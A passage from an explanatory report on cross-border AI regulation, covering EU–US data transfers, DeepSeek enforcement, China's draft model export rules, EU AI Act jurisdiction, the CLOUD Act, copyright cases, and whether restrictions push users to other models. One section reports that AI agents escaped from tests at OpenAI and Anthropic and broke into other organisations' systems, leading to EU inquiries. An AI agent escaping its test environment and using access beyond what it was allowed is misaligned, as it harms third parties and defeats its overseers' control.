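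The framework was still in force on 19 November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, so the Stuttgart firm can rely on it for now. If the Court of Justice strikes it down, the firm could turn to standard contractual clauses. These would work well enough if the court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, but would be much weaker if it objected to surveillance, because American agencies can also reach data that companies send under the clauses.

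The firm might also worry about past transfers. In January 2025, in *Bindl v. Commission*, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay damages to a man whose data it had unlawfully transferred. Satish thinks the ruling could lead to large class actions.

### What storage in Europe secures

Some providers let European customers keep their prompts and files on European servers. The firm would have to read such an offer closely, because a provider can store the complaint in Europe but run the model in America. The complaint then crosses the Atlantic for the few seconds it takes to process, and the transfer rules apply.

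If the provider both stores and processes the data in Europe, regulators can inspect the servers and local courts can order the provider to preserve or delete files. The provider also depends less on the framework, as long as nobody outside Europe has access to the data. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

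Local storage also leaves the supplier in control of the model. A server in Frankfurt would have kept the firm's files safe in June 2026, but the firm would still have lost access to Fable 5. An American parent company may also have to obey American demands for data it holds abroad. The firm could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

A law that requires only a local copy does even less for privacy. On one reading, Kenya's rule on strategic data requires only that a serving copy stay in the country. That copy would help Kenyan authorities and hospitals reach the records during a dispute, but it would not stop someone abroad from reading another copy.

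### DeepSeek and transfers to China

The European Commission has never declared that China protects personal data adequately. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025, and the company stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China. DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

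In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek had ignored her request to withdraw the app, stop the data transfers or make them lawful. She turned to the app stores because she had little direct power over a company without a European branch. Apple and Google then had to decide whether to remove the app.

South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and found that the company had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. It stopped doing so in April, and downloads resumed later that month.

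All three regulators acted against the hosted service, so their objection does not apply to a German company that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers.

### Bulk data in American law

American restrictions on data depend more on who might get the data than on privacy. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, limits access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies with close ties to them. The rule applies once the data covers more than a set number of Americans within twelve months.

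| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, so an American hospital group could not sell 20,000 anonymous patient records to a Chinese laboratory for AI training. It could hire a Chinese company to process them, but only if it met federal security requirements. The definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that is lawfully public, such as data in widely distributed media, so the rule does not restrict most web crawling.

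The rule can also cover a model if the model can reproduce the data it was trained on. One of the rule's examples describes an American company's chatbot that was trained on bulk health data and can reproduce the records in its answers. If the company knows or should know this and sells access to a Chinese customer, it is in effect selling the records.

### When training data restricts a Chinese model

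China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives two classes of data more protection than ordinary data. The Straits Times summarises the cyberspace regulator's definition of the first class, important data, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a narrower class with stricter protection, and covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends important data abroad. The definitions are so broad that companies depend on official lists and notices to know which class their data belongs to.

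Announcement 48, the draft of October 2026, would extend these classes from data to models. It would prohibit companies from exporting a large model that they trained on core data and offer as a service. Exporting a model trained on important data would require a licence. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on restricted geological surveys and sends only the weights to a mining firm in Brazil. Even though the surveys stay in China, the company would need a licence if they were important data, and it could not send the weights at all if they were core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to treat exporting the data and exporting the model as separate legal questions.

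The draft exempts a model from the licence requirement for important data if the company could lawfully have obtained that data from public sources. Otherwise, the model must meet all of these conditions:

- important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used;
- the important data has not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned;
- the company has taken the necessary security measures; and
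- the model's answers do not reproduce the important data.

The percentage alone would exclude few large models. If the limit applies to tokens, a Chinese model with as much training data as Llama 3.1 could include 15 billion tokens of important data:

15 trillion × 0.1% = 15 billion

That is enough for a huge number of survey reports, so the other conditions probably matter more. The result is less clear when a company trains a finished general model further on a small specialised collection, because important data might be a tiny part of everything the model has learned from but all of the data in the last stage. Even with the exemption, the draft's separate tests of size and capability still apply.

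Akin notes that China's Commerce Ministry plans to exempt API access to restricted models from licensing. The exemption would probably let foreign customers use a model hosted in China that was trained on important data. It might not cover a model trained on core data, because that model would be prohibited rather than restricted.

ChinaTalk classes the training-data entries as mainly state-security controls. Training data can raise security concerns because models can memorise passages from it, and skills learned from secret data could be valuable even if the model never reproduced a passage. But the draft is not fully consistent with the aim of protecting state security, because its planned automatic licences for open release may also cover these entries, which would let a company publish the weights of a model trained on important data.

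Enforcement would also depend on the companies' own records, because a customs officer cannot tell from a model's weights which surveys it was trained on.

### The costs of keeping data at home

Localisation laws require companies to store or process data inside a country. The security case for them is reasonable when the threat is a foreign owner or government. For example, a health ministry that keeps its records on local servers can still use those records if a foreign supplier cuts off its service. The case is weaker against hackers, who can attack a server in any country. A small local operator may also defend its machines less well than a large cloud company.

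Most estimates of the economic cost of restricting data flows come from simulations. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) modelled rules that governments had proposed or adopted and estimated losses of 0.4% of GDP for the European Union, 1.1% for China and 1.7% for Vietnam. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD and World Trade Organization, 2025) estimated that global GDP would fall by about 4.5% if every country fully restricted its data flows. It also estimated a fall of about 1% if countries abolished their rules entirely, because people would trust foreign services less. These results support rules that let data move under safeguards, but they depend on the models' assumptions about trade and trust.

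*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured what companies did, using records from a large cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computing. This is better evidence that data rules change behaviour, but it covers the whole GDPR, and the transfer rules are only one part of that law. The GDPR was also partly intended to make firms store less personal data, so not all of the reduction is a drawback.

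Where data is stored also affects emissions, though only slightly. Wilson and colleagues calculate that moving all of Hugging Face's datasets to Europe would cut the emissions from storing them by about 38%, because European electricity is cleaner on average. The total involved is roughly the yearly carbon footprint of 80 people.

Strict data localisation probably hinders AI use most in countries without suitable data centres. If Kenyan law required hospitals to process every prompt within the country, Penda Health could not use GPT-4o hosted abroad. It would have to persuade OpenAI to run the model in Kenya, or find an open-weight model and the chips to run it. A rule that covered only genomes or security records would avoid most of this difficulty and still protect the data whose loss would do the most harm.

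## Whose law applies to a model used in another country?

A Kenyan rule about servers in Kenya is fairly easy to apply, because a regulator can find out where a server is. But a hosted model may have its developer in one country, its servers in a second and its users in a third. Each government may claim jurisdiction, the legal power to regulate the model or the people involved with it. Governments base these claims on five kinds of fact.

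| Fact | A rule that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Where the developer or provider is based | The US CLOUD Act makes American providers hand over data under a valid legal order, even if they store it abroad |
| Where the server is | Kenya's data regulations require organisations to process certain strategic data in Kenya or keep a copy there |
| The user's nationality or ownership | The American remote-access rule depends on whether a data centre's customer has a Chinese parent company |
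| Where people use the output | The EU AI Act covers some foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU |
| Where a component comes from | American export law covers some chips that foreign factories make with American technology |

A rule can combine several of these facts. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer describe a draft European certificate for cloud services whose highest level required providers to store data and have their global headquarters in the EU. Later drafts weakened the requirement.

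The component rule once went much further. According to the National Law Review, the AI Diffusion Rule extended American export law to the weights of advanced closed models trained anywhere on facilities built around American chips. A French laboratory that trained such a model in France would have had to check American law before sending the weights to Brazil. BIS never enforced this provision and has since abolished the classification it relied on.

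### How the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies

Article 2 of the EU AI Act treats models and AI systems differently. A system is a product people use, such as a recruitment tool, and may contain a general-purpose model made by someone else. The act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so it covers an American company that sells German customers API access to such a model.

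The EU AI Act also applies to foreign providers and professional users of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU. For example, if a recruitment agency in Toronto runs software there to rank candidates for a German employer, the agency comes under the act because the employer uses the ranking in Germany. *Recital 22*, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives a similar example of a European company hiring a foreign contractor.

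It is less clear whether the Act applies if the agency did not expect its work to reach Europe. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article mentions only output that is used there. If a client in New York forwarded the ranking to its Berlin office, the article's wording would cover the agency, but the recital's might not. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. A cautious agency might therefore use its contracts to limit where clients send its rankings.

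A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents and met its other duties. It must keep the documents for ten years after the model goes on the market and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, though the representative may have little money of its own and no control over the model.

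Developers of open-weight models need no representative if their licence and published information are open enough. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), which the act presumes if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest Chinese training runs exceed this threshold, so their developers would probably need a representative even if they released the weights openly.

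### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office begins by requesting information. It can then evaluate the model, require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the developer has only ignored a request or given a misleading answer.

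The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because Mätzler's firm represents foreign developers under the act. The office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In other requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their missing summaries of training data. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to MLex, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some were Chinese.

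The Commission has since focused on the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

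OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. By early December it had not fined any developer under these rules or taken a general-purpose model off the market.

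The companies could argue that the act did not apply, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has said that the exemption ends if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 2 contains no such condition. It does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase poorly describes an accidental escape.

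The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale in Europe when the companies tested them, because the exemption covers only the period before release. It could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources similarly describe the escapes as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

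The AI Office may also lack the staff for such disputes. In a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What a contract with an American provider can exclude

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store them. Congress passed it after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give American investigators emails it stored in Europe. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the act as an explicit measure against evasion. Investigators still need a warrant, a subpoena or another valid order.

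If the engineering firm in Stuttgart stores its customers' complaints with an American AI provider in Frankfurt, it can negotiate many terms, but it cannot exempt the provider from American law.

| Term in the contract | Effect on a valid American order |
|---|---|
| The provider stores all data in Frankfurt | None, if the provider still controls the data |
| German law governs the contract | The provider must still obey the order |
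| The provider must warn the firm and challenge the order | The firm may gain time, unless a court forbids the warning |
| The provider deletes prompts at once | It has few or no old prompts to hand over |
| Only the firm holds the encryption keys | The provider can hand over stored files only in scrambled form |

Encryption protects stored files better than prompts. A model normally has to process the readable text of a complaint to draft a reply, so the text is exposed on the provider's machines at least briefly. Deleting prompts immediately helps protect past ones, but the firm has to trust the provider to do so. The firm can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model itself or by choosing a provider with no American parent or business.

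European law may forbid what the American order requires. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American court to cancel some orders if complying would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. Without such an agreement, a provider can still ask the court to consider the conflict, but may still have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

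### Training abroad and copyright at home

A country's copyright law generally covers copying done in that country. Developers normally have to copy training data to train a model, so which country's law applies can depend on where the computers are.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its photographs. Stability is a London company, but Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Getty then argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, like a model, could in principle be such a copy, but it rejected Getty's claim because the model's weights did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow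 point about its trademarks, and the judge later let Getty appeal on the question of the infringing copy.

A week after the High Court's judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result about OpenAI's models. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts could make the models reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model and that displaying them in answers also infringed copyright. The cases differ in their facts as well as their law, since GEMA could show almost exact text while the London court found no stored pictures. The Munich ruling on answers probably matters more to foreign developers, because a German user can receive an infringing answer wherever the model was trained.

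Neither ruling settles the matter for the whole EU. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice, in *Like Company v Google*, whether training a chatbot counts as copying and whether the chatbot's answers can infringe press publishers' rights. The Court of Justice's rulings bind national courts throughout the EU.

The AI Act instead requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with European copyright law (Article 53). According to Recital 106, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no developer gains an advantage from lower standards abroad. Hacker and colleagues think the act extends European copyright rules to other countries. Lancieri and colleagues consider this an open question, because the territorial limits of copyright may also limit the act.

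The cautious reading is stronger under copyright law. A recital cannot make copying in Texas count as copying in Germany, and the article requires only a copyright policy. But the Commission can ask for the policy, fine a developer that has none and, in a serious case, restrict its model, all without proving that the developer infringed copyright abroad. A photographer whose pictures an American laboratory copied in Texas would still have to seek compensation for the copying under American law.

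### Moving an activity or leaving the market

Stability's case resembles regulatory arbitrage, in which a company carries out an activity under looser rules abroad while serving customers in the stricter country. Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as an earlier example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and Europeans could search the scans.

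One account describes arbitrage as a sequence in which a government first regulates an activity on its own territory, and companies then comply, leave the market or move the activity elsewhere. If they move it, the government can tolerate the move or extend its law to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities extended their law, and can punish companies for fixing prices in another country if the agreement raises prices at home.

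Digital services are easier to move than factories, but Lancieri and colleagues think that companies seldom move them, partly because they expect governments to respond. Copyright and the AI Act suggest that AI developers can exploit differences between countries' laws more easily when training a model than when selling it, because a laboratory can choose where to train but has to enter the German market to sell to German customers.

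Companies can also leave that market. Google withdrew its search engine from China rather than accept the government's demands, and Meta stopped showing news in Canada. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back new AI products from Europe. Meta's open-weight models that could process images were harder to withhold, so it used the licence to deny rights to companies based in the EU. Apple only delayed its AI features, releasing them in the EU the following year.

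Companies gain some influence over the rules by threatening to leave. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the California governor's 2024 veto of an AI safety bill to lobbying by technology companies, though the state passed a different law on frontier developers a year later. Because a company that leaves a country loses its income there, the threat is more credible in a small market than in the EU.

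Alternatively, a company may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than several. Apple did this with the USB-C charging port after the EU required it. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI will follow this pattern, because governments consider it too important to leave to foreign rules. They expect mostly separate national regimes with occasional cooperation. The differences between American and Chinese export rules fit this prediction, but companies might still agree on common technical standards for testing.

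### A Californian model, a server in Singapore and a German user

Suppose a Californian company runs its model on servers in Singapore, and a German subsidiary of a Chinese group uses the model to screen job applicants. Five governments have some claim to jurisdiction over this arrangement.

| Government | What it can demand | How it can enforce the demand |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Data the developer controls in Singapore; a licence for foreign access, if it imposes one | Courts and agencies can penalise the developer at home |
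| European Union | Technical documents, evaluations and measures to reduce the model's risks | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model in the EU |
| Germany | Lawful handling of applicants' data and, from December 2027, compliance with the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Regulators can inspect and fine the subsidiary |
| Singapore | Protection of personal data and evidence for criminal cases | Authorities can inspect or seize the servers |
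| China | A security assessment before the parent sends important data abroad | Authorities can punish the parent and its managers |

American and German law overlap most on the applicants' files. The EU has not recognised Singapore's data protection as adequate, so the subsidiary needs another legal basis for sending the files there, such as standard contractual clauses. If an American investigator obtains an order for the files, the developer may have to produce them regardless of where the server is, even though Article 48 of the GDPR restricts such disclosure.

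Singapore has the most direct physical control but makes few demands specific to AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's AI governance tools as non-binding. The country's ordinary laws still apply, and its police do not need a special AI law to seize a server that contains evidence of a crime.

China has little direct power over the developer if it has no staff, property or customers in China. But China can still tell the parent to stop the subsidiary from using the model. Washington could also end the service by requiring a licence for foreign access, as it did in June. The American rule on remote access to chips is less likely to apply, because screening job applicants needs far less computing power than the rule's threshold. The developer's own rules might stop the arrangement before any government did. Anthropic,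 for example, refuses customers that are mostly Chinese-owned.

Governments can use these powers more easily to stop a service than to keep one running. If the US government forbade access, Germany could not make the developer continue, because the developer would face penalties at home. If the European Commission restricted the model in Europe, the developer could still sell it in Singapore. A developer whose service depends on several countries therefore has to satisfy every authority with effective power over some part of it.

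### Does legal control stay national?

National governments and the EU write these laws, but the laws often apply abroad. National borders limit enforcement more. Hacker and colleagues argue that small states in particular struggle to enforce rules against foreign developers because they cannot get hold of the people responsible or their assets.

The cases so far mostly suggest that what authorities can reach matters more than how widely they write the law. Ireland could fine TikTok because the company has a European headquarters in Dublin. DeepSeek, which had no European branch, told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it. China could make Meta give up Manus partly because Manus's founders were in China and could not leave.

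A government that cannot reach the developer can sometimes put pressure on another company. Berlin's regulator reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google, which control the main app stores. An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It sent these questions under a separate law on online platforms, so it did not have to find the apps' makers first.

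Hacker and colleagues recommend that countries without major developers regulate the organisations that use AI locally. Kenya might be unable to collect a fine from a laboratory in California, but it could tell a hospital in Nairobi to test a model before using it or to stop sending it certain records. Such rules would also work for open-weight models, whose developers may have no contract with the hospital. They would work less well against people who run downloaded models privately, because regulators would first have to find them.

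A country with many paying customers has more power over foreign developers, because it can threaten their sales. The EU has this power over large American companies, but less over a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. The Commission could order that laboratory's model off the European market, but copies Europeans had already downloaded would keep working.

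## When one route is closed, does AI spread by another?

When a government closes one route to AI, demand for AI remains. According to the substitution claim, a barrier on one layer therefore makes the layers still open more valuable, and people put more money and effort into them. For example, when American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, some rented chips in Malaysia.

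Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) claims that "any single point of control will be circumvented." A weaker claim is that some people get around a control, but later, at a higher price or with a worse result. If so, the control could still be worth having. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing models from download sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though copies remain elsewhere.

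To confirm that closing one route makes AI spread by another, researchers would have to show that use of the open route grew faster after the closure than before, and that it grew most among people who had lost access to the closed route. The open route would also have to serve the same purpose as the closed one. If the people who lost access went without, or if everyone else took up the open route just as quickly, the closure probably didn't cause the increase.

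### Chinese developers and open code

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American restrictions made open models more valuable to Chinese developers, because nobody abroad can withdraw a model that runs on a developer's own machines. They combine Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, records from GitHub (a website where programmers share code), scientific preprints and their authors' company affiliations, and American patents.

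For their main test, Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks on GitHub. A fork is a copy of a code project, or repository, that a developer makes in their own account, usually to change it. The counts covered five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023 and a further revision in December 2024. The baseline was the week just before each event.

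Weekly forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository among developers they associate with China and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States. That is roughly one extra fork a week for every seven repositories in the Chinese group and one for every 83 in the American group. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both countries equally:

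0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

The study also compared these repositories with ones unrelated to language models, to control for general changes in Chinese programming. The gap between the countries was widest around the events that directly restricted computing power.

After the controls of October 2022, Chinese papers on saving computing power also increased relative to American ones. Their topics included compressing models, adapting them with less computation and running them on phones.

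### What the timing can prove

This kind of comparison shows the effect of a policy only if nothing else changed for the affected group at the same time. DeepSeek published its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export rule, and a popular Chinese release would increase forks among Chinese developers even without a new rule. The baseline week for October 2022 probably fell in China's National Day holiday, when many programmers are away. The comparison with other repositories should remove most of any holiday effect, but the 0.143 figure does not include that correction.

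The method of locating developers is also crude. Jin and colleagues used the time of day, assigning forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in universal time, the Chinese group includes forks made during Europe's working day and the morning on the American east coast. The Chinese group also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so it would be three times the size of the American one if developers made forks evenly around the clock. Because a larger group tends to show a larger absolute rise, this could explain part of a twelvefold difference, but not all of it.

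Forks are only indirect evidence for the conclusion. A developer can copy a repository and never run it, and many of the language-model projects that Chinese developers copied were American. The research counts are also indirect evidence, because they record numbers of papers, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly in general.

China's turn to openness also has causes older than the chip controls. The government was already encouraging open collaboration in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, and companies wanted to win users. Jin and colleagues mostly write that the controls are "associated" with the changes, which is all their evidence supports. That evidence makes substitution plausible for Chinese developers, but it doesn't show how much of China's open AI would exist without the controls.

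### Common in papers, nearly absent from patents

Jin and colleagues also searched preprints for mentions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that American and Chinese researchers mention the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at companies in both countries mention models from both, but modestly favour their own country's. On GitHub, developers in the two countries copied new models about equally fast at first, but growth levelled off sooner in the United States.

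American patents, by contrast, often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think lawyers, procurement rules and political caution discourage companies from naming Chinese models, so the patents probably understate commercial use. Publication delays may also explain some of the gap. American patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so one filed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 would not have appeared until July 2026.

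The similar rates in science are hard to explain by substitution alone, because American researchers use Chinese models even though they can buy any American model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) offers other reasons, including cost, performance, language coverage and the platforms available to a researcher. Among papers that use only one family of models, it finds that recent open-weight use is concentrated in Chinese families, especially Qwen. It also finds that Chinese researchers are much more likely to choose open weights, even after allowing for publication date and field. Part of that difference may be substitution in response to a different barrier, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their hosted models in China.

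### Do restrictions push users to less governed models?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues against restricting open-weight models because people would switch to substitutes. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so their organisations either run an open one locally or send data to a foreign provider. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI secretly through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might hardly fall.

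Gomes supports this with evidence of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

The argument is weakest where it uses these facts to infer how users move, because none of them measures where people go after a government restricts a model. Smugglers evaded a control on hardware, Hugging Face grew while its models were freely available, and the employees in the survey broke a workplace rule.

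Gomes's claim about supervision is also doubtful for open weights. If restricting them moved people from private computers to hosted services, supervision would increase. The argument is stronger for restrictions on hosted models, because a blocked customer might download an open model and use it without monitoring.

Some people choose open models partly to escape supervision. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that members of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, complained of "paternalistic" safety filters in hosted models. They also valued privacy and low costs, and disliked providers changing a model without warning. But no government had closed off their other options, and they found open models generally less capable.

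Gomes claims that displacement may cancel some of the benefit of restrictions, not that restrictions always fail. The history of encryption supports part of the argument. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code, and model weights are just as easy to copy.

### Distillation

In distillation, a laboratory sends many requests to another laboratory's model and trains its own model on the replies. The new model can learn the form of good answers and ways of solving common problems. It may perform nearly as well as the original on tests that resemble the requests. The laboratory does not obtain the original's weights, its training data or the methods its developer used.

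Long tasks are harder to copy this way. Suppose an imitating model has a small probability ε of departing from what the original would have done at each step, and the steps are independent. Over T steps, the probability of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If ε is 1%, this comes to about 10% for a task of ten steps and 63% for one of a hundred. A departure need not ruin the task, but the imitator's training data contains few examples of how to recover, because the original model did not make the same mistakes. Taboga contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and is rewarded for success, so it practises recovering from its own errors. A laboratory could add such training after distillation, but it would need its own computing power.

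Providers also hide much of what would be most useful to an imitator. Many models work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps, which the provider can withhold, showing the customer only a summary. Some providers also slow or block accounts that seem to be extracting answers automatically.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting answers from Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed roughly 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, and said they concentrated on coding, using software tools and reasoning in long tasks. The strongest results later reported for Moonshot's Kimi K3 were in the same areas. OpenAI had made similar allegations about Chinese companies. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using extracted answers to develop K3, and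 no court has ruled on the claims.

The number of exchanges does not show how much they helped. Even if each of Moonshot's alleged exchanges held 10,000 tokens, the total would be 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text used to train Llama 3.1. That could not replace general training, although a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot in the last stages. There seems to be no independent estimate of the effect on any Chinese model. Virpratap Vikram Singh of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whom Taboga cites, argues that distillation may let Chinese laboratories match test scores they have not achieved on their own. Taboga considers the real value of distillation an open question.

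Distillation gets around limits on weights and know-how, but it requires access to the hosted model, so closing that access would hinder it too. Tech Policy Press relays a single-source report that fear of distillation by a China-linked group was one reason for the American order of June 2026.

### What substitutes cost

Other routes have not fully made up for China's restricted access to chips. The largest Chinese training runs are still well below the compute threshold in China's draft export rules, and Brookings lists limited access to large-scale compute and capital among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency. DeepSeek also relied on an American chip for V3 and R1, the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American rules. Because the company benefited from a gap in the controls, its success is weaker evidence of what it could have done under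 a complete ban.

Customers who replace an American model face costs too. Taboga compares the expense of running the same set of tests and the speed of each model's output:

| Model | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 177 |

GLM-5.2 is cheap and fast but less capable than Kimi K3 or Fable 5. Kimi K3 is closer to Fable 5 in ability but takes about twice as long to produce the same amount of text.

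Moving to another supplier also takes work. A company may have to reconnect its software, rewrite its instructions to the model and repeat its tests. Buyers have often paid more to avoid this. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Large savings can still persuade a company to move. The start-up Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, although no government had restricted its access to Claude.

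### Did users switch after June 2026?

The American order was an unusual test of this, because a leading model became unavailable overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare describes these announcements as direct responses to the order. But developers normally need much longer than a few days to build a competitive model. The order could have changed the timing and advertising of these models, though it can hardly explain why GLM-5.2 existed.

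CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers. The blog article *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tried to measure switching with weekly data from OpenRouter. The table's last column adds up the article's figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
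| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Z.ai probably gained mainly at the expense of other Chinese developers, since the combined Chinese share did not rise. This explanation fits the article's figures better than the article's conclusion that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share rose when Fable 5 came out and fell when it disappeared, and even in the last week of June Anthropic processed more tokens than in the week before the launch.

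The evidence is also weak. The zeros for Z.ai conflict with the article's daily figures, which show that Z.ai's older model already had a little traffic. Because GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, nobody can separate the effect of losing Fable 5 from the ordinary appeal of a cheap new model.

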